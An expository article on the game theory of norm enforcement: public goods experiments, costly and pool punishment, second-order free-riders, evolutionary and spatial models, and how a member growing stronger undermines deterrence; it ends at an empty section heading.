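# Can a group establish enforcement of its norms before one member grows too strong to be punished?

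## The question and the terms it needs

Norm enforcement means that members of a group detect violations of a shared rule and make the violator worse off. Irrigators fine a neighbour who takes water out of turn, and states keep police and courts for the same purpose. Economists, evolutionary biologists and political theorists have asked how such arrangements arise when each member would prefer to leave the work to someone else. An enforcement institution is an arrangement of this kind that lasts, with or without a central body to run it.

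Much of the theory assumes that members are roughly equal in strength. Hobbes stated this assumption in *Leviathan* (1651), writing that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by stealth or "by confederacy with others". If that holds, the group can always punish any member and can take as long as it likes to organise. The assumption may fail when one member's power grows faster than everyone else's. Power here means the ability to impose losses on others and to withstand the losses they impose. A member with enough power can break the rules and withstand any punishment from the others.

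Whether the group can hold such a member to its rules depends on two durations. The time to establish is how long enforcement takes to spread from a few punishers to most of the group. The time to outgrow is how long the growing member takes to become stronger than the coalition that would punish it. Enforcement that takes ten years to spread is in time if the member needs fifty years to outgrow the coalition, but too late if it needs two. Slow growth does not protect a group that never organises. If the member keeps growing, even organising in time only delays the point at which it is too strong to punish, unless the coalition also grows or uses its lead to limit the member's growth.

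### A public goods game with numbers

Researchers usually study the underlying conflict with the public goods game. Four players hold 20 tokens each. All decide at the same moment how many tokens to put into a common account and how many to keep, and every token in the account returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. A player who contributes c tokens therefore ends with

20 − c + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

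A contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group and costs its owner 0.6. If all four players contribute everything, each ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A defector is a player who takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing. A lone defector keeps 20 tokens and collects another 24 from the account, for a total of 44, while the three contributors get 24 each. Defecting earns a player 12 more tokens than contributing everything, whatever the others do, so four players who care only about their own tokens all contribute nothing and end with 20 each instead of 32.

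*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) used these numbers and added a second stage, in which players see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce their incomes. Paying to impose a larger loss on a violator is called costly punishment. Suppose the three contributors spend 3 tokens each, and each token spent removes e tokens from the defector. The defector then loses 9e tokens, which outweighs the 12 gained by defecting if e is greater than 1.33. At e = 3, the defector ends with 17 tokens and the punishers with 21. At e = 1, the defector still has 35, more than the 32 from cooperating.

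Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, ran the same four-player game with 120 people over ten periods and changed only e. Mean contributions were 4.69 tokens without punishment, then 8.05, 11.83, 15.87 and 17.03 as e went from 1 to 4. Contributions fell over time at e = 1, stayed about level at e = 2, and rose only at 3 and 4. This matches the direction the arithmetic predicts, but the turning point is somewhat higher than 1.33. Punishers may have spent less than the example supposes; if each spent 2 tokens, the threshold would be exactly 2. Six groups for each value of e are too few to locate the turning point precisely.

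*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which varied 14 features of the game at once across 360 conditions and 7,100 participants. The option to punish raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players held, but its effect on group earnings ranged from a 43 percent gain to a 44 percent loss, depending on the rules. Whether players could talk to each other helped most in predicting how groups with punishment would fare, and the impact of a punishment relative to its cost helped least. Longer games made punishment more effective only where players could talk.

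This is a reasonable caution against treating e as the most important variable among players of similar strength. It is weaker evidence about a player who is becoming too strong to punish, because in Alsobay and colleagues' study each coin spent on punishment removed at least one coin from its target. They also suggest that talk helps partly because it lets punishers coordinate, and the number of punishers affects the threshold in the same way e does.

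### How growth ends deterrence

Suppose the fourth player becomes harder to hurt, so that e falls by half, from 3 to 1.5. Three punishers spending 3 tokens each still remove 13.5, so defection remains unprofitable. Another halving brings e to 0.75 and the loss to 6.75, which leaves the defector 5.25 tokens ahead. Deterrence has ended even though the other three watch as closely, spend as much and are as willing to punish as before. They could restore it by spending over 5.3 tokens each, but every further halving of e would double that amount.

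A member can also become harder to punish by growing richer. A fourth player who holds 40 tokens saves 0.6 × 40 = 24 by contributing nothing, so 9e must now exceed 24 and the threshold for e doubles to 2.67. Whether wealth protects a defector in this way depends on the form of the sanction. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, each punishment point took away ten percent of the target's income for the period rather than a fixed sum. Under that rule, six points would deter a lone defector of any wealth, with each contributor paying 2 tokens to assign two points. This is because six points remove 60 percent of the defector's whole income, which is always more than the 0.6 tokens saved on each token withheld. A member who only gets richer therefore outgrows fixed fines but not proportional ones, while a member who learns to dodge, resist or hide income outgrows both.

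This arithmetic omits retaliation, which Nikiforakis and Normann prevented by never telling players who had punished them. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* points out that punishers outside the laboratory risk injury, revenge and lost relationships. A stronger target can also hit back harder, so a member's growth weakens deterrence both by making each punishment hurt less and by exposing the punisher to more harm.

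### Who pays for the punishing

The threat works only if the contributors carry it out, and each of them has a reason not to. Fehr and Gächter noted that selfish players would never punish in the last round, when punishing costs tokens and gains them nothing. Everyone would foresee this, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier round, so no one would contribute, with or without a punishment stage. But in groups that stayed together and could punish, 82.5 percent of participants contributed everything in the final period. Without punishment, between 53 and 75 percent contributed nothing by then.

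So people do punish at a loss, but a second-order free-rider, who contributes and leaves the punishing to others, does better. At e = 3, two punishers who spend 3 tokens each remove 18 from a defector, which is enough to deter defection. The third contributor benefits from the same deterrence without punishing, and ends with 24 tokens while the punishers have 21. If all three contributors leave the punishing to others, nobody punishes and the defector keeps the full 44. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, cooperators who do not punish gradually displace those who do as the group evolves, until free-riders can exploit it again.

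A group could punish second-order free-riders too, but *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) points out that while everyone contributes there is nobody to punish, so those who would punish look exactly like those who would not. The share of non-punishers can then drift upward unnoticed. Enforcement may therefore weaken during the same years in which one member gains strength.

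How visible the shirkers are depends on how the group organises punishment. In peer punishment, members act individually after a violation and pay for each person they punish. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) uses a common form of the model, in which each punisher in a group of G players fines each defector β/(G − 1) and pays γ/(G − 1) to do so. The ratio β/γ corresponds to e. In pool punishment, members pay in advance into a common fund for punishing violators, much as taxpayers fund a police force. They pay the same amount whether or not anyone breaks a rule. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011) shows that, without defectors, peer punishers therefore earn as much as other cooperators, while pool punishers always earn less.

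With a punishment pool, the group can see who has not paid in, even when nobody is defecting, and can fine these second-order free-riders along with the defectors. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, offered groups of five both pool and peer punishment. When the rules also fined second-order free-riders, a majority of the group paid into the pool in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds, and average earnings dropped. In the words of Sigmund and colleagues, "Efficiency is traded for stability". A pool is also in place before the first violation, whereas with peer punishment the group learns how many members will punish only after somebody has defected, which may be too late.

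### Three meanings of "outgrow"

A member can grow too strong for one punisher, for the coalition that forms, or for everyone else together, and these three thresholds differ widely. The table lists them for the game above. The last column is based on the assumption that e starts at 4 and halves every year.

| Who punishes | Tokens spent in all | Defection stops paying if e exceeds | Deterrence fails after |
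|---|---|---|---|
| One contributor, spending 3 | 3 | 4 | no time at all |
| Two contributors, spending 3 each | 6 | 2 | 1 year |
| Three contributors, spending 3 each | 9 | 1.33 | 1 year 7 months |
| Three contributors, spending all they have | 72 | 0.17 | 4 years 7 months |

The growing member and its growth rate are the same in every row. The rows differ in how many of the others punish and how much they will give up to do it. The time to outgrow therefore depends partly on the group, and the two durations are not independent, because each punisher who joins gives the rest more time to join.

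Being too strong for one other person to punish is common and little cause for concern. Hobbes assumed that one person might be stronger than another, and based his argument on people's ability to join forces. At the far extreme, a member is too strong for everyone else to punish even together. Hobbes's insecure man keeps mastering others "till he see no other power great enough to endanger him". *Hume on Resentment* examines a passage in which David Hume considered such an imbalance, imagining rational creatures so much weaker than their human neighbours that they were "incapable of all resistance". Hume held that human dealings with them would not count as society, which "supposes a degree of equality".

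In the race between an institution and a growing member, the member's immunity to the coalition that actually forms matters most, and the member can gain it long before becoming stronger than the whole group. At e = 1.5, effective punishment takes at least three punishers, so a single second-order free-rider makes the defector safe. A common fund can fail in the same way. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) treats a punishment pool as unsustainable when its contributors are too few to pay for punishing all the free-riders in a population. Few coalitions would attempt what the bottom row of the table describes, since punishers who spend all 24 of their tokens end with nothing.

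Evidence on the two durations comes from several fields. Researchers use evolutionary and spatial models to compute how punishment spreads, and how fast, under assumptions they can change one at a time, though many of these models give every player the same strength. Models of coalitions and bargaining start from unequal strength. They show when a coalition is self-enforcing, meaning that no subgroup can expel the rest and then be safe from a further expulsion. They also show when a bargain fails because of a commitment problem, in which a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now. Controlled experiments, mostly with people and lately with AI agents, record what players do when punishing lowers their own payoff, usually for small stakes and within an hour or so. Studies of animal groups and small-scale societies cover real differences in strength and real injuries, but those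 differences were not randomly assigned. Only the historical record includes members who grew stronger for decades under institutions meant to restrain them, but such cases are few, and the best-known ones are famous because of how they ended.

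## Models of how punishment becomes established among equals

Evolutionary models follow a large population whose members each use a fixed strategy, such as contributing and punishing, or never contributing. Members meet in groups and collect payoffs. Strategies that earn more then spread, either because their users leave more offspring or because others copy them. The standard equation for this process is replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. If punishers have a share z and everyone else defects, the equation becomes

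change in z per unit of time = z × (1 − z) × (punishers' payoff − defectors' payoff).

The payoff difference determines the direction of change. The factor z × (1 − z) makes change slow when either strategy is rare.

Take the four-player game from the previous section with e = 3, and let chance put players into groups. Every punisher contributes 20 tokens and spends 3 tokens on each defector in the group. A defector meets 3z punishers on average and loses 27z tokens to them. A punisher gives up 12 tokens by contributing and pays 9 × (1 − z) for punishing. The punishers' advantage is therefore

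27z − 12 − 9 × (1 − z) = 36z − 21.

Punishers earn less than defectors if they make up less than 7/12 of the population, about 58 percent, and more above that. At a share of 5 percent they earn 19 tokens less, because each pays to punish many defectors, who each lose little. At 95 percent they earn 13 tokens more, because they have few defectors to punish. Game theorists call such a game bistable because a population of punishers and a population of defectors are both stable, and the starting share of punishers determines which one results.

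The time needed to establish punishment is therefore the time punishers take to reach the threshold plus the time they take to spread from there. The models differ mostly in how long the first step takes.

### Punishing those who do not punish

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, considered punishers who gain more from others' cooperation than they lose by enforcing it. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise the result, punishment can then increase at first, but second-order free-riders keep it from exceeding a modest frequency.

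"Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" shows that punishment can become common and stay common if punishers also punish members who fail to punish. Someone must then punish those who neglect this second duty, and so on without end, unless a single rule covers every kind of failure. The mechanism works whatever the rule requires, which is why the title includes "or Anything Else". Members who expect punishment for breaking a custom, and for tolerating those who break it, will keep up the custom even if it benefits nobody, so stable enforcement is not evidence that a group's rules are good. The threat of punishment also doesn't help punishers while they are rare, because a few of them cannot make ignoring them worse than complying.

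### Waiting for enough others

The punishers described so far punish every defector they meet, even when acting alone. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, considered this unrealistic, because ethnographers report that people gossip first and punish only when most of the group regards punishment as legitimate. In their model, groups of 18 form at random and stay together for 25 periods on average. Each punisher first signals willingness to punish, which reduces its payoff enough that nobody gains by signalling and then not punishing. If at least τ other members signal, the punishers contribute and punish anyone who does not contribute. If fewer signal, they defect and punish nobody. Non-punishers defect until someone punishes them, and contribute after that.

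Each punisher also loses less when more take part. When n punishers act against a defector, each loses k/n², where k is the loss from punishing alone. Four punishers, for example, lose a sixteenth of k each, or a quarter of k between them. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles justify this by arguing that a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt any of the punishers. If the total loss stayed the same however many took part, punishers would have to be much more common before punishment became stable.

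A rare punisher now gives up only the payoff needed to send one signal. This is still a loss, and the game still has two stable states when groups form at random. If one individual in a thousand is a punisher, the chance that a punisher has another among its 17 groupmates is under 2 percent.

The minimum starting share that punishers need to spread can disappear if they are grouped together slightly more often than by chance. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles set the relatedness within groups at 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. If each groupmate of a rare punisher is independently a punisher with probability 0.07, the rare punisher has at least one fellow punisher in the group 71 percent of the time and at least three 11 percent of the time. When a contribution is worth four times as much to the group as it costs the contributor and τ is 1, 2 or 3, punishers spread from any starting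 share. The population then settles into a mixture of punishers and non-punishers, with cooperation in most groups. When a contribution is worth only twice its cost, punishers cannot spread while they are rare, whatever the value of τ.

This outcome survives second-order free-riders, who replace the non-punishers but leave the share of punishers about the same. In a group with exactly τ + 1 punishers, any punisher who quits ends the enforcement and loses the cooperation that came with it, so each does better by continuing to punish.

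At τ = 3, four punishers out of 18 are enough, and groups achieve about two thirds of the gains they could reach with higher thresholds. But punishers who require more partners cannot displace those who require fewer, so the coalition does not grow. Enforcement that starts this way therefore tends to depend on a small part of the group, and a member who is gaining strength will become too strong for four punishers to control sooner than for all 18.

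Defectors in this model never punish anyone. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (Rand, 2014) reports that the result fails if defectors can punish. This is a serious objection, since a defector who can retaliate has good reason to.

In Huhh's (2018) model, from *Sanctioning by Institution, Skepticism of Punisher and the Evolution of Cooperation*, punishment starts through similar caution and without relatedness. Members can pay into a punishment fund before the game, and everyone in the group sees how many did. "Skeptical" punishers pay, then contribute with a probability equal to the share of their groupmates who also paid. A skeptical punisher in a group of defectors loses only the fee. Two in the same group can do better than the defectors, so two simultaneous newcomers are enough for the strategy to start spreading. With groups of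 five and a population of 100, two particular people land in the same group only 4 percent of the time, and this chance falls as the population grows, so the result holds only if the population is not too large. Punishment must also be fairly mild, because the fund fines skeptical punishers too when they defect.

### Opting out, and the choice between peer and pool

Without such caution, rare punishers depend on luck. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, noted that punishers will eventually spread by chance through a population of defectors, but that this can take so long that most of the time there is no punishment or cooperation. They were commenting on a model by Hauert and colleagues, in which members could stay out of the joint project and earn a fixed income alone.

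Sigmund and colleagues compared peer and pool punishment in a model with the same option to stay out for a fixed income. This income is higher than what defectors earn among themselves, so loners, who stay out, replace defectors. When almost everyone stays out, the few who take part meet in small groups. Some of these groups happen to consist entirely of contributors, who do well, and others copy them. If the contributors also punish, enforcement becomes established; otherwise, defectors exploit them and the cycle begins again.

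In this model, members copy whoever earns more and occasionally try a strategy at random. If these random choices are very rare, the population spends nearly all its time with everyone using one strategy. The table gives the share of that time in which punishers dominate, for a population of 92.

| Available punishment | Contributors who do not punish go free | Punishers fine them too |
|---|---|---|
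| Pool only | 14% | 100% |
| Peer only | 94% | 94% |
| Both | 94% peer, under 1% pool | 100% pool |
| Either, with no way to opt out | 0% | 0% |

Peer punishers can spot second-order free-riders, who cooperate but do not punish, only when a defector is present. The population rarely holds more than two strategies at once, so the three types rarely coexist, and fining second-order free-riders makes no difference to peer punishers.

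The transition probabilities that Sigmund and colleagues derived imply that pool punishers who fine non-payers take over a population of defectors after 15 random experiments on average. In their main simulations, a population of 100 makes one experiment per million updates, so the takeover takes an average of 150,000 updates per member. More frequent experiments would shorten the wait in proportion, up to a point. Without fines for second-order free-riders, about one experiment per hundred updates destroys cooperation.

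Peer punishment becomes established about as quickly but does not last. In a population of 92, non-punishing contributors displace it after 276 experiments on average, and it returns after about 18 more. Punishment is therefore in place about 94 percent of the time, but a member could grow too strong to be deterred during one of the gaps.

The last row of the table limits the result most, because this route to enforcement exists only where members can leave. Farmers on a shared river, for example, cannot withdraw from it.

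### When a punishment fund lasts

In Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, nobody can opt out, and the fund needs a quorum. If fewer than a fraction ζ of the group pay in, each payer loses γ and the fund punishes nobody. Above the quorum, payers split a fixed total cost, so each pays γζ if the whole group pays. The fund fines defectors β, and fines contributors who do not pay into it a smaller amount, αβ. Contributing to the public good costs c. A population made up entirely of punishers is stable if

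γζ < αβ and γζ + c < β.

Both conditions follow from what a single member gains by leaving. A member who stops paying into the fund saves γζ and is fined αβ. One who also stops contributing to the public good saves γζ + c and is fined β. Everyone else still supplies the public good, so nothing else changes for that member.

In one of Ishikawa and Fontanari's examples, groups have 50 members, ten of them form a quorum, c = 1, β = 3, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.2. Each punisher pays 0.3 into the fund, which is less than the fine of 0.6 for not paying. The full cost of being a punisher, 1.3, is also less than the fine of 3 for defecting. If α falls to 0.05, the fine for not paying drops to 0.15 and no longer exceeds the payment. Contributors who do not pay gradually displace the punishers until the fund loses its quorum, and then defectors take over. A fund can also fail because it is too expensive. At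 γ = 12.5 and α = 0.9, the fine for not paying still exceeds the payment, but the full cost of being a punisher exceeds the fine for defecting.

A population of defectors is stable at every setting, so the founders still face a threshold. In the first example, with very large groups, punishers must make up 20 percent of the population if everyone else defects, but 50 percent if everyone else contributes without paying into the fund. The second figure is γζ/(αβ), and doubling α to 0.4 reduces it to 25 percent. Fining non-payers therefore makes the fund easier to establish as well as to keep. If the group has little time, this is a stronger case for second-order punishment than stability alone.

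### Defectors who protect the punishers

In most of these models, enforcement counts as successful when defectors disappear or become rare. In *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2026), enforcement lasts only if some defectors remain. Members meet in pairs, and one can give up 1 unit of payoff to raise the other's by 3. The punishing strategy, integrated strong reciprocity, combines three rules. Members who use it help any partner if someone helped them in the previous round. Otherwise, they help partners with a good reputation, and give up 0.5 units to reduce the payoff of partners with a bad one by 1.5. Only members who follow all three rules keep a good reputation.

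When everybody cooperates, a group can drift unnoticed towards non-punishers, which threatens peer punishment. The presence of defectors prevents this drift. Unconditional helpers then help people with bad reputations instead of punishing them, so they get bad reputations and become targets themselves. Their payoffs are also always lower than those of defectors, because helping lowers their payoffs and others treat them the same way. The group therefore contains defectors where it would otherwise contain second-order free-riders. This protection holds even if keeping track of reputations slightly lowers payoffs, whereas the same strategy without its first rule collapses under that condition.

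With these payoffs, Sasaki and Uchida's formula gives a threshold of 18 percent and a stable share of punishers of 70 percent. Removing punishment lowers the stable share to 50 percent and the average payoff from 1.13 to 0.75, but it also removes the threshold, so cooperation can grow from any starting share. A group that starts with very few cooperators might therefore do better to begin with reputation alone and add punishment later.

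The model assumes that everyone knows everyone's reputation without error. It also assumes that the remaining 30 percent of defectors are interchangeable and harmless, which would be false if one of them were the member growing stronger.

### An estimate of the time to establish

If punishers have a constant advantage s over everyone else, the ratio of punishers to others grows at the rate s per generation, where a generation is one round in which members can change strategy. For punishers to go from 5 percent of the group to 95 percent, the ratio must rise from 1/19 to 19, a 361-fold increase. This takes ln(361)/s = 5.89/s generations, or about 59 at s = 0.1. Starting from 1 percent instead of 5 percent adds only about 16 generations at the same s.

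The time this takes depends on how strategies spread. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles treat punishing as heritable, so 59 generations would take humans roughly 1,500 years. If members instead reviewed their behaviour every month and copied their more successful neighbours, 59 rounds would take about five years.

A constant advantage is the favourable case for punishers, because in a bistable game their advantage is zero at the threshold and grows only as they become more common. The next table uses the token game, whose threshold is 58.3 percent, and scales payoffs so that the advantage reaches 0.1 when everyone punishes.

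| Starting share of punishers | Generations to 95%, constant advantage of 0.1 | Generations to 95%, token game |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | 35 |
| 60% | 25 | 71 |
| 59% | 26 | 86 |
| 58.4% | 26 | 126 |
| 58% | 26 | never |

Punishment takes about 40 generations longer to spread each time the starting share of punishers is ten times closer to the threshold. Just above the threshold, punishers earn barely more than defectors, so defectors have little reason to switch.

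In Ishikawa and Fontanari's first example, with very large groups and no non-paying contributors, the fund begins to fine defectors at full strength as soon as a quorum of 20 percent pay. By their equations, punishers then go from 21 to 95 percent in about 14 rounds of updating, and starting from 25 percent saves only one or two rounds. Punishers die out if they start below 20 percent. A group that can gather its founding members by agreement, instead of waiting for them to appear one at a time, may therefore skip most of the wait. None of these models describes how a group would reach that agreement.

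All of these models assume that no player's strength changes. The loss from a punishment and the cost of imposing it are the same for every target and stay constant however many generations enforcement takes to spread. In the token game the threshold share is 7/(3 × (e + 1)), so it rises as e falls. A group that starts at 60 percent with e = 3 moves toward full enforcement, but if e falls to 2.88 before the share has risen, the threshold rises above 60 percent and the group's punishers begin to disappear.

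## Spatial simulations of defectors and punishers

In the previous section's models, any member can meet any other. In spatial simulations, each player has a fixed site on a square grid, called a lattice, and plays with a few neighbours. In each round, players add up their payoffs, compare totals with their neighbours and tend to copy those who earned more. The simulation usually starts from a random arrangement of strategies and runs for thousands of rounds, until their shares settle or only one remains.

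### How clusters protect cooperators

In *Necessity and Chance*, May summarised the model he and Nowak published in 1992. Each player either always cooperates or always defects. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Players play against their eight nearest neighbours and themselves, which is reasonable if each player stands for an organised group. Each player then adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. With these payoffs, cooperators would die out if players met at random instead of playing their neighbours.

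When b is 1.9, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators scores 9. A lone defector among them scores 8 × 1.9 = 15.2, so all eight neighbours copy it. Its own score then drops to 0, because all its neighbours now defect.

Whether defection spreads depends on the shape of the boundary between defectors and cooperators. Along a straight edge, each defector touches three cooperators and scores 5.7. The cooperator opposite scores 6 from playing itself, the two cooperators beside it and the three behind it, so defectors on the edge switch to cooperation. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 9.5, which is more than any cooperator can score, so the block grows at its corners.

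These comparisons explain the thresholds that May gave. Clusters of cooperators grow if 3b is less than 6, which means b is below 2. Clusters of defectors grow at their corners if 5b is more than 9, which means b is above 1.8. Between these values, both kinds of cluster keep growing, colliding and breaking up, and the share of cooperators stays near 32 percent from almost any starting arrangement. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) likewise traces the start of such chaos to small local patterns that become unstable.

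Distance also limits how fast a strategy can spread. The pattern around a single defector widens by one site on each side per round, so it takes 49 rounds to reach the edges of a lattice 99 sites wide. In a population a hundred times larger, this would take about ten times as long.

### How distance helps punishers

*Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) added peer punishment. Each player forms a group of five with its four nearest neighbours, so everyone belongs to five groups. Each contributor puts in 1, which the group multiplies by r and shares equally among its members. Punishers contribute, fine each defector in the group β/4, and lose γ/4 for each fine. The other players are defectors, cooperators who do not punish, and defectors who punish other defectors. Each of the four strategies starts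 with a quarter of the sites.

In a mixed population, defectors win this game. On a lattice of 10,000 players with r = 4.4 and β = γ = 0.1, most players defect after 10 rounds, and non-punishing cooperators are the largest group after 100. By round 500, punishers and non-punishing cooperators occupy separate areas with defectors between them. By round 2,000, the non-punishing cooperators are gone and punishers hold most of the lattice, with a few defectors among them.

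Punishers hold territory against defectors better than second-order free-riders, who cooperate but don't punish. Punishers also move into the areas that the free-riders lose, so they never have to beat the free-riders directly.

The fines in this run are too small to deter anyone by themselves. A player who defects in a group with four punishers saves 1 − 4.4/5 = 0.12 and pays 0.1 in fines. In a well-mixed population, defectors would therefore take over even if everyone started as a punisher. On the lattice, a defector's neighbours copy it and stop contributing, which lowers its income, so a small fine can be enough to stop defection from spreading.

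Helbing and colleagues mapped the outcomes for r = 2.0, 3.5 and 4.4. Defectors take over if r is low and the fine is small relative to its cost. At every r, punishers take over the whole lattice if the fine is large enough, and the ratio of fine to cost they need falls as r rises. At the higher values of r, punishers and defectors can also coexist without any non-punishing cooperators. Punishers also displaced non-punishing cooperators in groups of up to 25, and results were similar on random networks where everyone had four neighbours.

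When a punisher gives up very little payoff to punish, defectors who punish other defectors can also survive. At r = 3.5, β = 0.12 and γ = 0.005, they and the cooperating punishers eliminate ordinary defectors within 12,000 rounds. The fine has to be moderate, because defectors who punish are fined too. *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) reports that higher fines raise cooperation when the punishers cooperate, but not consistently when the punishers are defectors.

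Spatial structure lets punishers win, but often slowly. If fines are high, defectors disappear early. Punishers and second-order free-riders then earn the same, so their clusters change only by chance. Punishers eventually win because they are already in the majority, but Helbing and colleagues had to run some simulations for up to ten million rounds. Occasional new defectors speed this up considerably by restoring the punishers' advantage. If a round is a month, as in one of the previous section's estimates, even the 2,000-round run would last 167 years. A round need not be a month, but a group could not count on this process to finish before one member grew too strong to punish.

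### Pool punishment and cycles

In Sigmund and colleagues' model, pool punishers seldom lasted unless they also fined members who did not pay into the pool. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* shows that they can last on a lattice without such fines. Each pool punisher pays γ in every group it belongs to. A defector loses β in any group with at least one pool punisher, however many there are. The table shows which players remain as β increases when γ is low.

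| r | γ | Players who remain, from the lowest fines to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.01 | Defectors → defectors and punishers → punishers → all three, in cycles |
| 3.5 | 0.01 | Defectors → defectors and punishers → all three, in cycles |
| 3.8 | 0.05 | Defectors and cooperators → defectors and punishers → all three, in cycles |

In the cycles, non-punishing cooperators replace punishers because they avoid the fee for punishing. Defectors then replace the cooperators, and punishers replace the defectors. This happens in different places at the same time, so all three survive. When they coexist this way, raising the fine can reduce the number of punishers, because weaker defectors let more non-punishing cooperators survive and displace punishers.

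At some settings, the outcome depends on chance. At r = 3.5 and γ = 0.4, with a fine just below 1.30, the cycles grow until one strategy dies out. Punishers take over the whole lattice if the non-punishing cooperators die out first, and defectors take over if the punishers do. One group could therefore end up with full enforcement and another with the same rules could end up with none.

The outcome also depends on population size. At r = 2.0, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.79, punishers took over a lattice of about 152,000 players from a random start. This result was misleading, because the cycling state displaced the punishers when the two met. A random start led reliably to the cycling state only with more than two million players. Most real groups are much smaller, so they may settle into states that would not last in a very large population.

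A well-mixed population is often bistable, so punishers spread only if they exceed some share of the whole. On a lattice, however, a compact block of pool punishers can take over a population of defectors if the block is large enough and the fine is high enough relative to the fee. So founders who live close together may not have to wait until punishers are common everywhere.

Adding peer punishment to pool punishment does not always help. Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, put peer punishers and pool punishers on one lattice. Peer punishers prevailed in most settings, and pool punishers survived only where peer punishment was weak. In some settings the two kinds of punisher cancelled each other's effect and defectors won.

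### Players with unequal strength

All the players so far are equally strong. *Social diversity and promotion of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2007) gave each of 90,000 players a fixed multiplier at the start. When two players meet, the smaller of their multipliers scales both payoffs. Nobody punishes, and b again measures the temptation to defect. With equal players, cooperators died out once b exceeded 1.01. That limit rose to 1.20 when multipliers followed a uniform distribution and to 1.34 when they followed a power law. Under that power law, the median multiplier is 0.41 and one player in a hundred has a multiplier above 9.

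Inequality helps cooperators here because neighbours who copy a strong cooperator start cooperating and raise its income, while those who copy a strong defector start defecting and leave it nobody to exploit. The benefit faded when strong players were close together, since a strong defector then no longer depended only on its weaker followers.

In *How Wealth Accumulation Can Promote Cooperation*, Chadefaux and Helbing (2010) let players keep their gains, so differences in wealth develop during the game. When two players meet, the wealth of the poorer one sets the stakes. On a lattice of 10,000 players, defectors do well at first and cooperation almost disappears. The surviving cooperators are inside clusters, where they have grown rich by dealing with each other. Defectors, surrounded by other defectors, have little to stake, so they can no longer do these cooperators much harm. The cooperators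 then spread over almost the whole lattice.

Lee, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation*, studied the same mechanism with players in a line. Without differences in wealth, cooperators spread only if cooperating costs less than 50 percent of the benefit it gives. When wealth accumulates, the limit rises to about 70 percent. At a cost of 68 percent, their formula implies that wealth deep inside a cooperating area doubles about every 27 rounds, while lasting defectors' wealth does not grow. Defectors advance at first, then the boundary stalls. Cooperators push it back once each player near it is about 1.56 times as rich as the next one towards the defectors. In a small population, defectors can take over before this gap develops.

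In this race between growth and invasion, it is the cooperators who grow. This is largely because the poorer player's wealth sets the stakes, so a rich defector cannot take more from a poor neighbour than the neighbour can put up. Lee and colleagues left other rules, such as stakes that depend on a player's own wealth, for future work.

de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, included players who take resources by fighting. Fighters force each neighbour into a contest in which both stake part of what they own, and the winner takes the loser's stake. In the main simulations, a player who stakes ten times as much as its opponent wins 74 percent of the time. Everyone also loses 10 percent of their resources each round. If players stake more than about 40 percent of their resources, fighters and cooperators can coexist and defectors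 disappear, unless defecting is very tempting.

Fighters die out if larger stakes improve the odds much more than this, because cooperators are richer on average and win more of the contests. The coexistence also collapses if resources never decay, which de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues attributed to some players accumulating resources without limit. Limiting how long a member can keep its winnings may therefore matter as much as the odds in a contest.

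Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Punishment in bipartite societies*, modelled a mixed population of two subgroups, each of which fined only the other's defectors. Cooperation was stable when both subgroups imposed equal fines, but unequal fines undermined it in the whole population.

### Many small defectors or one large one

In most of these models, defection spreads because neighbours copy successful defectors. Each new defector is as easy to punish as the first and leaves fewer cooperators to exploit. A member who gains strength without being copied does not lose cooperators in this way.

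In Helbing and colleagues' game with r = 2.0, β = 1 and a low cost of punishing, a defector on a lattice of 160,000 punishers saves 0.6 in each group but loses 1 in fines, so defecting leaves it worse off. If one member always defected and became so hard to hurt that it lost only half as much in fines, it would gain 0.1 per group by defecting. Neighbours who copied it would lose the full fine, earn less than the punishers around them and tend to switch back. Defection would probably stay within a small patch, and punishment would look almost completely successful from the final shares, even though it had failed to deter the strongest member.

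The lattice also limits who can fine a player, because the player's five groups contain only 12 of the other 159,999 players. Proportional fines do not remove this limit. In *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference* (2026), punishment takes a larger share of a defector's payoff when more of its neighbours cooperate, but players farther away cannot add to it. Local interaction therefore helps punishers against defectors who spread by imitation, but a single growing member only has to become too strong for 12 neighbours to punish.

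## Models of punishment when one player is stronger

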